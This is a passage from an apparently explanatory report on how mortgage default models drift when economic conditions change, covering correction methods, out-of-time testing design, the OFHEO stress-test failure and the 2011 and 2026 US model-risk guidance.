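In a standard summary, a and c are fixed, but in Tan's version they depend on unemployment and house prices, so the same missed payment can count for more, and for longer, in a recession. After six months, about 26% of a missed payment's effect remains if a is 0.8, and about 74% if a is 0.95. The economy also affects how large arrears must be to count as a problem and how quickly the effect of a borrower's worst month fades.

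The table shows the change in AUC from the baseline. Each range covers repeated runs from different random starting points.

| Training and test loans | Series as plain inputs | Series controlling the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, 2004–2010, split at random | +0.017 | about +0.014 |
| Fannie Mae, 2004–2005 to 2007–2009 | −0.002 | +0.015 to +0.021 |
| Freddie Mac, 2004–2005 to 2007–2009 | – | +0.006 to +0.013 |
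| Fannie Mae, 2015–2016 to 2020–2021 | – | +0.004 to +0.005 |
| Freddie Mac, 2015–2016 to 2020–2021 | – | +0.001 to +0.002 |

The plain inputs worked slightly better with a random split but made the ranking slightly worse in the crisis test. Tan attributes the worse ranking to the way trees split data. Unemployment ranged only from 4.4% to 5.6% in the training data, so a tree puts a rate of 10% in the same group as 5.6%. The formulas that control the summaries are smooth and keep responding beyond that range, which could have gone badly wrong but helped in this case.

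Two further experiments support the explanation that the gain came from the economic information itself. The same kind of summary with fixed settings changed the AUC by no more than 0.002. When Tan replaced the economic series with the calendar date, the AUC fell by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another, so a general time trend can't account for the gain.

The gain is real but modest. In the Fannie Mae crisis test, AUC rose by 0.015 to 0.021 from a baseline of 0.857. The gain also depended on averaging five sets of boosted trees. Of ten runs without averaging, six were clearly better than the baseline and three were clearly worse. The smaller Freddie Mac gain is a better guide to what to expect, because Tan fully specified that test in advance but added three of the five Fannie Mae starting points after seeing the first results. However, both companies' loans went through the same crisis,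 so the tests cover two groups of borrowers but only one economic episode.

Most of the gain came from ranking loans made in different years against each other. When Tan replaced the national house-price index with state figures, the method showed no clear improvement in ranking borrowers from the same cohort. That limits its value to a lender choosing among this month's applicants. It may be more useful to a bank that owns loans from many years and is deciding which to monitor. At a cutoff that accepts 80% of the test loans, the method's ranking would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 accepted loans, but this calculation also pools three years of loans.

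In the pandemic test, the Freddie Mac gain could have been due to chance. Default rates hardly rose, and forbearance affected which missed payments became recorded defaults. Tan concludes that the large benefit appears only when an economic shock affects borrowers' payments.

All the crisis tests used models trained on boom data and tested on bust data. A lender with a model trained on 2006 to 2009 loans has the opposite problem, and the gain may not carry over. In Kiefer and Mayock's tests from crisis to recovery, including actual economic changes as plain inputs was usually enough to reduce the worst overpredictions. Kiefer and Mayock used logistic regression, which also extends smoothly beyond its training range, and measured the number of defaults. Tan measured only ranking, so the results don't show whether the method would have predicted the right default rate. A direct comparison would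 require training Tan's model on crisis loans, testing it on loans made after 2010, and reporting both ranking and default-rate accuracy.

### Worst-case training and stable relationships

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error over all its loans, while robust training tries to minimise the average error in the group where that error is highest. If each cohort is a group, low error in common kinds of years can't offset high error in a rare bad one.

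This limits extreme errors but can't correct for a change in the overall level of risk. Suppose a lender has to choose one default rate for both the 2007 and 2015 cohorts, whose actual rates were 11.8% and 1.4%. The choice that minimises the largest proportional error is √(11.8 × 1.4), or about 4.1%, which is wrong by a factor of 2.9 for both. That rate may suit a lender that has to survive either kind of year, but it is a poor basis for pricing loans in either.

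Invariant training looks for relationships that hold in every group. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, it would probably keep the credit score and give little weight to LTV at closing. But LTV becomes very informative when prices fall, so discarding it would remove a useful warning of losses in a crash. Current equity would probably be a better stable input.

Lenders already use a simpler safeguard, fixing the direction of an effect in advance. Kiefer and Mayock's 2016 model gave unemployment a negative weight. A rule that higher unemployment can never lower predicted risk would have set that weight to zero. The model would then have ignored unemployment, rather than predicting lower risk as unemployment rose in a recession.

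Such rules don't make a model stable by themselves. Tan also tested summaries that follow them on data from a 2024 public competition run by Home Credit, a consumer lender. The competition scored models on how well they ranked borrowers over time and penalised any decline. Without economic data to control them, the new summaries did well in tests on randomly chosen loans. On the final weeks of data, which the organisers had kept hidden, the score fell from 0.209 to 0.044 in one version and to 0.137 in another.

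### Overlays

Of these corrections, only an overlay can account for something new, such as the payment pauses of 2020, before there is data on it.

An overlay often takes the form of a recalibration with a guessed intercept. For example, a bank that expects relief to prevent two-thirds of defaults multiplies its PDs by one-third. The guess can be badly wrong, and applying it equally to every loan assumes that relief helps all borrowers in the same proportion. Adjusting the affected loans separately is better where the bank can identify them, such as federally backed mortgages with a right to forbearance.

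Overlays also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. Suppose a model predicts a default rate of 2%, and a bank adds an overlay that raises the prediction by half, to 3%, because it expects conditions to get worse. Conditions do get worse, and a year later the bank recalibrates the model to the new default rate of 3%. If the bank forgets to remove the overlay, its prediction becomes 4.5%. This mistake is easier to avoid if the bank records at the start which condition the overlay stands for and which later figures would show that it is no longer needed.

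### Choosing a correction

Modelers can combine several of these corrections, for example by training on many years of data with economic inputs and then setting the intercept from recent outcomes.

| Correction | Shift it addresses | Data it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | An equal change in every loan's odds | About 100 recent defaults for a margin of 20% | Removed 64% to 93% of the calibration gap on LendingClub loans; would have cut a 363% mortgage error to about 42% |
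| New slope, or an intercept for each segment | Some changes in the effects of inputs | Many more recent defaults, in every segment | Worked examples; one slope can't fix LTV without distorting the credit score |
| Reweighting | Covariate shift only | Characteristics of new loans, and similar old loans | Mathematical proof; the simulated mortgage test is uninformative |
| Outcomes for rejected applicants | Selection by the lender | Credit-bureau records or trial approvals | Worked example |
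| Pooling good and bad years | Conditional shift, by averaging over it | Complete cohorts from different conditions | Average error of 61% on purchase loans, in a test that used future data |
| Refitting to recent loans | Both kinds, once conditions have settled | A large, complete recent cohort | Error of at most 5% from 2012 to 2015, but about 148% from 2007 to 2010 |
| Local effects that vary over time | Changes in the level of risk in an area | Up-to-date defaults by location | Small gains for single loans, larger ones for portfolio losses |
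| Economic inputs with pooled years | Conditional shift that follows prices and jobs | Loans from booms and busts, and a good forecast | Average error of 14% on purchase loans with a perfect forecast; much larger errors on some refinancings |
| Economic control of payment summaries | Differences in risk between cohorts | Monthly payment records and published series | AUC gains of 0.006 to 0.021 from boom to crisis; small or absent in the pandemic |
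| Robust training or fixed directions | Extreme errors from unstable effects | Cohorts from different conditions, or knowledge of the right direction | Worked examples; fixed directions didn't prevent a decline on Home Credit's later loans |
| Overlay | Conditions with no precedent in the data | Expert judgement | Many banks used overlays in the pandemic, when the expected surge in defaults didn't happen |

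## How can a model be tested for conditions that have not yet occurred?

A model fitted to a random 80% of the 2007 purchase loans will almost certainly pass a test on the other 20%. That hold-out sample would contain about 181,000 loans, enough for a correctly specified model to predict the number of defaults to within about 1.5%. Yet the 2007 model in Kiefer and Mayock's tests overpredicted 2015 defaults by 363%.

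A hold-out test can catch overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training loans. But it won't reveal whether the model depends on the conditions of 2007, because the training and hold-out samples share those conditions. A larger hold-out sample measures the model's performance under those conditions more precisely, without providing more evidence about how it would perform in another year.

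*Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) has the same limit. It uses 91,563 Freddie Mac loans, all made in 2007 and 2008, so any loans held back for testing are crisis loans too. The records continue until the end of 2020, but the later years cover only borrowers who had neither defaulted nor refinanced by then, and these borrowers are a poor guide to new ones.

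### Building an out-of-time test

A sound test reproduces what a lender could have done on a particular day. With a 24-month definition of default and a decision date of 1 January 2010, the steps are:

1. Fix the decision date, and choose the inputs, bands and cutoffs using only data available by then.
2. Train on loans whose 24 months have ended, which means loans made by the end of 2007.
3. Leave out loans made in 2008 and 2009, so that the gap is as long as the default period.
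4. Score the loans made in 2010, and compare the predictions with outcomes once the last of those loans completes its 24 months at the end of 2012.
5. Move the decision date forward a year, refit the model, repeat the test, and report each year separately.

Some loans from the two omitted years have already defaulted by the decision date, but no loan made in 2009 can have completed 24 months without defaulting by then. A lender that added only the loans with known outcomes would therefore add bad loans and no good ones. A hazard model can use the recent loans properly because it counts every month that a loan survives.

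In *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, Glasserman and Li (2021) use a rolling test with no gap on Freddie Mac loans. They predict whether a loan will be at least 180 days late within two years, moving the training year forward from 2003 to 2013. The table shows their first test and a version with the full gap.

| | As published | With a full gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training loans made in | 2003 | 2003 |
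| Training outcomes from | 2005 | 2005 |
| Test loans made in | First quarter of 2004 | First quarter of 2006 |
| Test outcomes from | First quarter of 2006 | First quarter of 2008 |

In the published version, the model scores loans made in early 2004 using outcomes from as late as the end of 2005, which no lender had at the time. The training outcomes also cover almost all of the test loans' first two years, so the training and test loans went through much the same housing market. A lender could first have used this model on loans made in 2006, whose first two years extended into the crash.

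Glasserman and Li's test AUCs are not good evidence of stability either. They used 80% of each training year's loans for training and 20% for validation. For logistic regression, each test AUC is within 0.001 of the average of the training and validation AUCs, weighted by those shares. The reported test AUCs may therefore describe the training year's loans and not the next year's.

Testing a model without a time gap between the training and test loans can make it look much more accurate than it would be in use. Kiefer and Mayock's 2007 model overpredicted by 12% for 2008 loans, which such a test would use, but almost certainly by 148% for 2010 loans, the first full cohort that a lender could have scored with it.

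The gap between training and test loans can also be too short. In the boom-to-crisis experiments, Tan left out only the 2006 loans, but each outcome took three years to complete: 12 months of payments, then a 24-month forecast. A lender scoring the January 2007 loans a year later would have had complete outcomes only for loans made up to about the end of 2004. When Tan ended the training data there, the AUC gain from economic data fell to between 0.004 and 0.009, compared with 0.016 and 0.021 in the corresponding runs of the main test. Tan attributes the drop to the narrow range of economic conditions in a single year of loans. Whatever the cause, the smaller gain is closer to what a lender could have achieved in 2008.

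Models fitted to monthly records need a further precaution, because a cutoff date alone doesn't separate the loans. With a 2009 cutoff, a loan taken out in 2005 and still being repaid in 2012 has records in both the training and test data. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, found that 75% of mortgages had records on both sides of a cutoff placed four-fifths of the way through the data. A classifier could also determine almost perfectly whether two records 6 to 18 months apart came from the same loan.

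Hendel measured the effect by scoring the same test records using models trained with and without other records of the same loans. Including those records raised the AUC by 0.043 when all the training records came before the test records, and by 0.032 when there was also a time gap between the two sets. In this experiment, every record of a defaulting loan was labelled a default, so a model that could match a test record to a loan in its training data could also predict the label. The inflation may be smaller in a forecast of next year's defaults. On a hospital forecasting task, Hendel found no inflation when training used only patients' earlier hours with complete outcomes.

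A lender scoring new borrowers should therefore put all of a loan's records in either the training data or the test data. A bank monitoring loans it already owns can train on their earlier months, because it will have those records when it uses the model.

Agencies publish economic figures after a delay, so the test has to include a delay too. Xu, for example, lagged unemployment and mortgage rates by one month and house prices by two.

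Separate results for each year matter because an average can hide large errors in opposite directions, such as underprediction as a crisis begins and overprediction after it.

### Why a million loans can be one observation

All the loans in a test year share the same economy, however many there are. The single-factor model shows how much this matters. It gives each borrower i a level of financial strength:

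Aᵢ = √ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · εᵢ

Z is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution and are independent. The correlation ρ sets how much the economy matters. A borrower defaults if Aᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the long-run average probability of default and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for εᵢ gives the default rate in a year when the economy is Z:

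Default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Z) / √(1−ρ))

Suppose p is 2% and ρ is 0.15, so Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.054. In a median year, Z is 0:

Φ(−2.054 / 0.922) = Φ(−2.23) ≈ 1.3%

In a one-in-a-hundred bad year, Z is −2.326:

Φ((−2.054 + 0.901) / 0.922) = Φ(−1.25) ≈ 10.6%

For a million independent loans with a 2% default rate, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000,000), or about 0.014 percentage points. But the default rate in this model varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, more than 150 times as much. A million loans from one year therefore provide about as much evidence about the long-run default rate as 41 loans with unrelated outcomes. A lender would need about 19 independent years of data to reduce the standard error to half a point. Real years are not independent, and the loan-level records contain only one deep national fall in house prices.

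About two-thirds of years in this example have a default rate below 2%. A model that predicts the correct long-run average will therefore overpredict in most single-year tests.

A single year of data also isn't enough to estimate ρ. Lowering ρ from 0.15 to 0.05 would reduce the default rate in the one-in-a-hundred year from 10.6% to 5.8%. The million loans are much more useful for comparing borrowers within the same year, because the same economy affects all of them.

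### Four tests that go further

A lender can test a model for conditions that have not yet occurred by making fuller use of past recessions. Each of the tests below relies on an assumption that the test can't confirm.

| Test | Question | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a whole economic period | Do relationships from other periods hold in this one? | The other periods are varied enough, or the model's formula extends correctly beyond them |
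| Use regions whose prices fell at different times | Does the response to falling prices carry over to other places? | Borrowers and lenders behave similarly across regions |
| Feed in the economy that actually occurred | Did the model or the economic forecast cause the error? | The chosen series capture the conditions that affected borrowers |
| Run a hypothetical scenario | How large would losses be in conditions nobody has observed? | The model's responses stay correct outside its training data |

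To leave out a period properly, a lender has to exclude loans by when their outcomes occurred, not just by when they were made. Leaving out 2007 to 2009 means dropping nearly all loans made from 2005 to 2009, because a loan made in mid-2005 was still in its 24-month outcome window in early 2007. Tan followed this rule in the pandemic test and dropped all loans made from 2017 to 2019, whose outcome periods ran past the start of forbearance. Kiefer and Mayock's pooled tests left out one cohort at a time and did not follow this rule. Tests that leave out a period usually train on later loans as well as earlier ones. They can show whether a relationship holds in the omitted period, but not what a lender could have predicted at the time.

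Regional downturns provide more episodes for testing a model. House prices in Massachusetts fell in the early 1990s, and loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984 had unusually heavy losses. A lender could fit a model without data from one of these regions and then use it to predict defaults there. This would test the model's response to local prices while much of the rest of the country was doing better. It wouldn't show what happens when prices fall almost everywhere and lenders across the country cut back together. The borrowers may also differ. When Gerardi and colleagues added the earlier Massachusetts crash to their training data, their predictions for later subprime buyers got worse.

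Testing a model with the economic conditions that actually occurred, as in Kiefer and Mayock's perfect-foresight models, removes the error in forecasting the economy and leaves the model's own error. The predictions still depend on how the data are organised. Gerardi and colleagues found that models following each loan would have predicted a smaller rise in foreclosures than occurred. Their main model instead followed each homeowner from purchase to sale.

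The economic forecast needs its own out-of-time test. Follain and Giertz (2012) compared house-price projections for metropolitan areas with the actual changes from 2008 to 2010. Their earlier model had ranked the hardest-hit areas adequately but greatly underestimated how far prices would fall. Their newer models projected much larger falls, some larger than those that occurred. But removing the data from after mid-2006 changed the projections substantially, so some of the newer models' apparent success may depend on data from after the market had turned.

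A lender has no outcomes to compare with predictions for a hypothetical scenario, but it can check whether the predictions move in a sensible direction. Kiefer and Mayock's 2016 model would fail this check because its predicted risk falls when unemployment rises. Passing the check doesn't show that the predicted losses are the right size or that the scenario is severe enough. Follain and Giertz address severity by simulating many house-price paths and looking at the worst 1% or 5%, but these extremes depend on the price model and the past prices used to estimate it.

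### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and required it to test whether the two companies could survive ten years of severe stress. The test took effect in 2002. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in each of the 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

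Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its default model to loans made from 1979 to 1997 and never refitted it. Frame and colleagues ran the model on actual house prices and interest rates, counting a completed foreclosure as a default. It predicted a two-year default rate of around 0.5% for both 2007 and 2008. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and rose to 2.5% in 2008. Bad forecasts of house prices or interest rates can't explain the gap, because the model used the actual figures.

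Refitting the same formula every quarter to the latest seven years of data would have cut the error after 2006 by about half. The weight on LTV changed most visibly. In data from before 2000, loans with an LTV above 90% were about four times as likely to default as those with an LTV below 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely to default according to the refitted model.

This happened even though the model had a separate input for the probability of negative equity, which OFHEO updated with house prices. But OFHEO used price indices for whole groups of states, which miss local crashes. Frame and colleagues replaced them with county prices and added local unemployment, credit scores and documentation. This version predicted the surge in defaults in 2006 and 2007, then overpredicted defaults from 2008 to 2010. Most of the improvement came from county prices and unemployment,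 while credit scores and documentation made little difference.

OFHEO's price scenario was also too mild. It copied the path of prices in the West South Central states, which include Texas, from 1984 to 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and later fell by 11% from their peak, compared with almost 18% in the national crash. The delay before the fall mattered because loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

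The table shows when each version's estimated losses, minus income from guarantee fees, would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of loan balances.

| Version of the model | Minimum exceeded, OFHEO's price path | Minimum exceeded, actual price path | Estimated loss in third quarter of 2008, OFHEO's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refitted | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
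| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.70% |
| Refitted, with more inputs | Around the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | About 3.70% |

With both improvements, the regulator would have had two years' warning. But that estimate relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew the path prices would take, and Frame and colleagues chose the extra inputs after the crash. They also dated each default back to the borrower's last payment, although a foreclosure can take a year or more. Unless they removed the unfinished cases, a model refitted at the end of 2007 would have included defaults that nobody could have confirmed by then.

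Even the improved test gave no warning in 2005. It covered only loans the companies already had, and more than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Its results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues consider implausible. Including future loans would have required assumptions about their number and risk. In 2002, Congress's audit office advised against including them because it considered such assumptions speculative.

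OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required that anyone with the data be able to apply the test, so OFHEO published every equation and weight, and any substantial change would have been cumbersome. Frame and colleagues also point to the companies' political influence over OFHEO, whose budget depended on Congress each year.

### What does a pass prove?

The unchanged OFHEO model's errors from 2002 to 2006 were fairly small underpredictions, so it would probably have passed annual out-of-time tests in those years. Passing is evidence that a model worked for the loans and conditions in the test period, and some evidence that it would work in similar periods. But house prices did not fall nationally in any year from 2002 to 2006.

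The evidence is weaker if the lender used the test period to choose the model. In the single-factor example, suppose one model correctly predicts the long-run default rate of 2% and another predicts 1.3%. The second model will be closer to that year's default rate in about 59% of years. A lender that chooses between them using one year of data will therefore choose the wrong model more often than not, even with a million loans.

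Trying many models and selecting the one with the best score also tends to overstate performance. If 20 equally good models have AUCs that vary independently by about 0.01 through chance, the best score will be about 0.019 too high on average. Variation of this size is realistic. In an early version of Tan's crisis test, changing only the random starting point of the boosted trees moved the baseline AUC by 0.014.

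Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, examined how well past performance identifies the better model. Using Brazilian small-business loans, they made 48 comparisons between a model fitted to one bank or group of banks and a model fitted to the whole banking system. The model whose predictions correlated more strongly with defaults in the training data also did so a year later in only 26 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

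A different method picked the better model in 34 of the 48 comparisons. It treated the average of the two models' predictions as the true risk, simulated defaults many times, and chose the model that usually did better. But the comparisons used only eight dates, so they were not independent. The researchers also tried three methods on the same comparisons, which makes the best result look somewhat better than it would on new data.

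One safeguard is to settle the analysis before looking at the final test period. Xu registered the test periods, hypotheses and tolerance for error before downloading the loan data, and kept the data from January 2016 to August 2025 sealed until the analysis was set. Even with the data sealed, a researcher already knows about events in those years, such as the pandemic. The test period also works only once, because a lender that changes its model after seeing the results has used that period to build the model. With a 24-month definition of default, the lender must then wait at least two years to test the changed model on new loans.

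## What do supervisors expect of validation on later periods?

US bank supervisors name out-of-time testing as one way to check a model, but they don't require it. The European Union does require it of banks that use their own default models to calculate capital. Neither the US guidance nor the EU regulation specifies how long the gap between training and test loans should be, so a bank can technically comply with either by using an easy test.

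Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees most other state-chartered banks. All three used the same guidance on models until they replaced it in April 2026.

### The 2011 guidance

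The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the older guidance, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It divides validation into three parts: checking that the model's design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

Back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, required a bank to compare forecasts with outcomes from a period it had not used to develop the model, over the same horizon as the forecast. The full text, attached to the OCC's bulletin, adds that results on hold-out samples are "not substitutes for back-testing". A bank that tested its model only on a random fifth of the loans from the training years would therefore not have met the requirement.

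The definition still allowed a weak test. Suppose a bank finished Kiefer and Mayock's plain model of 2007 purchase loans at the end of 2009 and reviewed it a year later. The newest cohort with complete outcomes would have been 2008, for which the model overpredicted by only 12%. At the next review, after two years of lending on the model's predictions, the bank could have used the 2009 loans, for which the model almost certainly overpredicted by 119%.

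For models with long horizons, the agencies wanted "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use, as well as the full back-test later. They also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year. They warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. For example, a bank whose credit model doesn't account for changes in underwriting could make costly decisions before it sees that the model's performance has deteriorated.

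Under the 2011 text, a bank that adjusted a model was also supposed to run the original and adjusted versions side by side and compare both with outcomes. For the 2007 model recalibrated to 2012 outcomes, this comparison would have favoured the recalibrated version but also shown how much error remained.

The agencies were wary of banks that defended a model by calling it conservative. They noted that an assumption that is conservative at first may not stay so, and that its effect on a complex model can be hard to see. Crisis-trained mortgage models, for example, can predict too many defaults overall and still understate the relative risk of FHA loans.

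### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that testing during development "may include" out-of-sample and out-of-time tests, comparisons of different assumptions and methods, and a critical look at the data. It lists back-testing separately, as one example of outcomes analysis.

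| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on another period | Back-testing on a period not used in development, over the model's full horizon | Out-of-time testing and back-testing are options |
| Hold-out samples | Not a substitute for back-testing | Out-of-sample testing is an option, with no warning about its limits |
| Outcomes that take years | Early-warning measures, followed by a full back-test | No specific advice |
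| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and the data |
| Adjusted models | Compare the old and new versions with outcomes | No specific advice |
| Poor performance | Adjust, recalibrate or redevelop, with independent review | Consider overlays, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |

Monitoring is the one area where the new text addresses old data slightly more directly. In both versions, a bank considers whether changes in its products, exposures, activities, clients or market conditions have affected the model. The 2026 version adds "data relevance" to that list. Supervisors could reasonably ask a bank still using loans from 2006 to 2009 why those loans remain relevant, even if its products and customers haven't changed since it built the model.

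The new text also adds overlays to the list of responses. In 2011, the agencies allowed judgmental adjustments to a model's output, but their passage on monitoring mentioned only adjusting, redeveloping or replacing the model. The addition reflects what banks did during the pandemic. The new text has no advice on when to remove an overlay, which is when a bank can count the same deterioration twice.

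The agencies also ask banks to look at the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. If a bank's mortgage PD and LGD models were both trained on crisis loans, and each now predicts double the true figure, the expected loss is four times the true figure. Validating the models separately would show an error of 100% in each but miss the combined error of 300%.

Supervisors put less emphasis on validators' independence than before. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on who reports to whom. That is sensible, but separate staff are still useful in out-of-time testing, because a validator who controls the data can keep developers from seeing the final test period early.

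### How much force does the new guidance have?

The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if they rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. According to Orrick, the earlier threshold was $1 billion.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's text and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) both state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states instead that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The joint text implies much the same for all three agencies, because a footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management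 of model risk.

An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for skipping an out-of-time test. If the bank's reserves are far too small because it relied on a model that had stopped working, the examiner can act on the unsafe practice and use the missing test as part of the evidence. This approach probably protects more against models that predict too few defaults than against those that predict too many. A bank that overpredicts defaults may turn away good borrowers or overcharge them, but it is less likely to fail.

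Under the new text, how much checking is appropriate also depends on the model's materiality, which is determined by its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it covers, and its purpose. A default model that helps set reserves for a large mortgage portfolio would rank high on both. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. A fitted default model should still qualify, but a simple spreadsheet calculation doesn't, nor does a fixed approval rule with no such theory behind it.

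At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance*, which had an appendix on safety, soundness and legal compliance in credit scoring. The OCC did not replace it with new credit-scoring guidance, so its examiners now work from the general guidance.

### Machine learning and generative AI

The 2026 guidance covers conventional machine learning, including the random forests and boosted trees discussed in earlier sections. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to manage them under their general risk-management practices.

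In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would "in the near future" ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI. Nearly three months later, the request was still planned, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Charles River Associates.

The OCC then issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's term for artificial intelligence, adopted in an executive order that autumn, and doesn't imply systems more capable than people. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. In a footnote, the OCC confirms that the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework matters mainly for the systems the guidance left out.

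The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new duties for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a guide to what examiners may consider. Examiners may look at whether monitoring covers rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance, and they may find some model-risk principles "instructive" for generative systems.

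Many lenders will need both documents for a single loan decision. Suppose a language model estimates an applicant's monthly income from bank statements, and boosted trees use that estimate to predict default. The April guidance covers the trees and the November framework covers the language model. If the vendor updates the language model and it starts to count irregular earnings as income, the same applicant's debt-to-income ratio will fall. This is a conditional shift not caused by the economy, and an out-of-time test of the trees on older income figures would not detect it.

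*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

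### The argument over flexibility

Supporters of the new approach say that following the old guidance had become a compliance exercise. Orrick reports industry complaints that examiners applied it more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told those banks that they didn't need to validate every model each year. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also argues for the new approach, saying that the 2011 guidance addressed the danger of using bad models, while the 2026 guidance also recognises the danger of not using models.

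OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports a version of this argument. The regulator left the test's default model unchanged partly because changing the published rule would have been cumbersome. A bank that must complete a long validation before every recalibration may also keep an outdated model longer than it should.

Critics say the agencies have left too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, makes this complaint about AI, especially AI agents. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a broader dispute, in which the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. She was concerned about cyber risk from AI, not mortgage models, but the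 same limits would affect an examiner who thought a default model was out of date.

For the problem in this report, the case against the change is stronger on one narrow point, because the agencies could have dropped the annual cycle and the detailed advice on organisation but kept the sentence about hold-out samples. That sentence took banks little effort to follow, and it ruled out the test that a crisis-trained model is most likely to pass. Large banks may well keep testing on later periods anyway, since they built their procedures around the 2011 text. It is harder to predict whether they will still do so in ten years, after those procedures have been rewritten.

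### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose models affect far more mortgages than any single bank's models do. Its basic guidance, FHFA (2013), also covers the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to banks and other mortgage lenders. The April 2026 guidance did not replace FHFA (2013), because FHFA was not one of the three agencies that issued it.

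FHFA's *Supplemental Guidance to Advisory Bulletin 2013-07* (2022) is more specific than the banking agencies' new text about models already in use. FHFA expects the companies to track each significant model through the business cycle and to set alert levels before the model is put into use. An alert should come before the model's error reaches the limit management can accept. For example, a company that could tolerate a 30% error in predicted defaults might set the alert at 15% to leave time to investigate.

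The bulletin also covers overlays, which FHFA calls "on-top adjustments". A company should document why it needs an overlay, how it will apply it and for how long. Calling an adjustment conservative is not enough to justify it. If the company keeps needing the same adjustment, it should review whether the model needs to change. A lender that followed these rules in 2021 would have had a date for reconsidering its pandemic overlay.

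FHFA also recommends challenger models, which use a different method to predict the same thing as the main model. A challenger trained on loans made after 2010 would be a useful check on a main model trained on crisis loans. The company can compare the two models' forecasts for this month's applicants well before any of them could default. If the forecasts differ by a factor of four, they depend on the choice of training years, but the comparison doesn't show which model is right.

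The FHFA has been withdrawing bulletins, including several documents in October and December 2025. As of March 2026, its list of rescinded bulletins did not include the 2013 guidance. Anyone relying on the 2022 supplement should check the latest list first. The same applies to the FHFA's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Risk Management* (2022), which warns about algorithms built on incomplete or unrepresentative data.

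Credit scores have a separate, stricter procedure. FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) is a binding rule that sets out four phases Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must go through to validate and approve a score, starting with an open call for applications from developers. The rule covers the scores but not the default models that use them, which fall under the general guidance.

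### Lenders that are not banks

Nonbank companies make most US home loans, and the banking agencies' guidance is not addressed to them. But many of these lenders approve loans with Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's underwriting software and then sell the loans to those two companies. In those cases the default model belongs to a company that FHFA supervises, which partly fills the gap.

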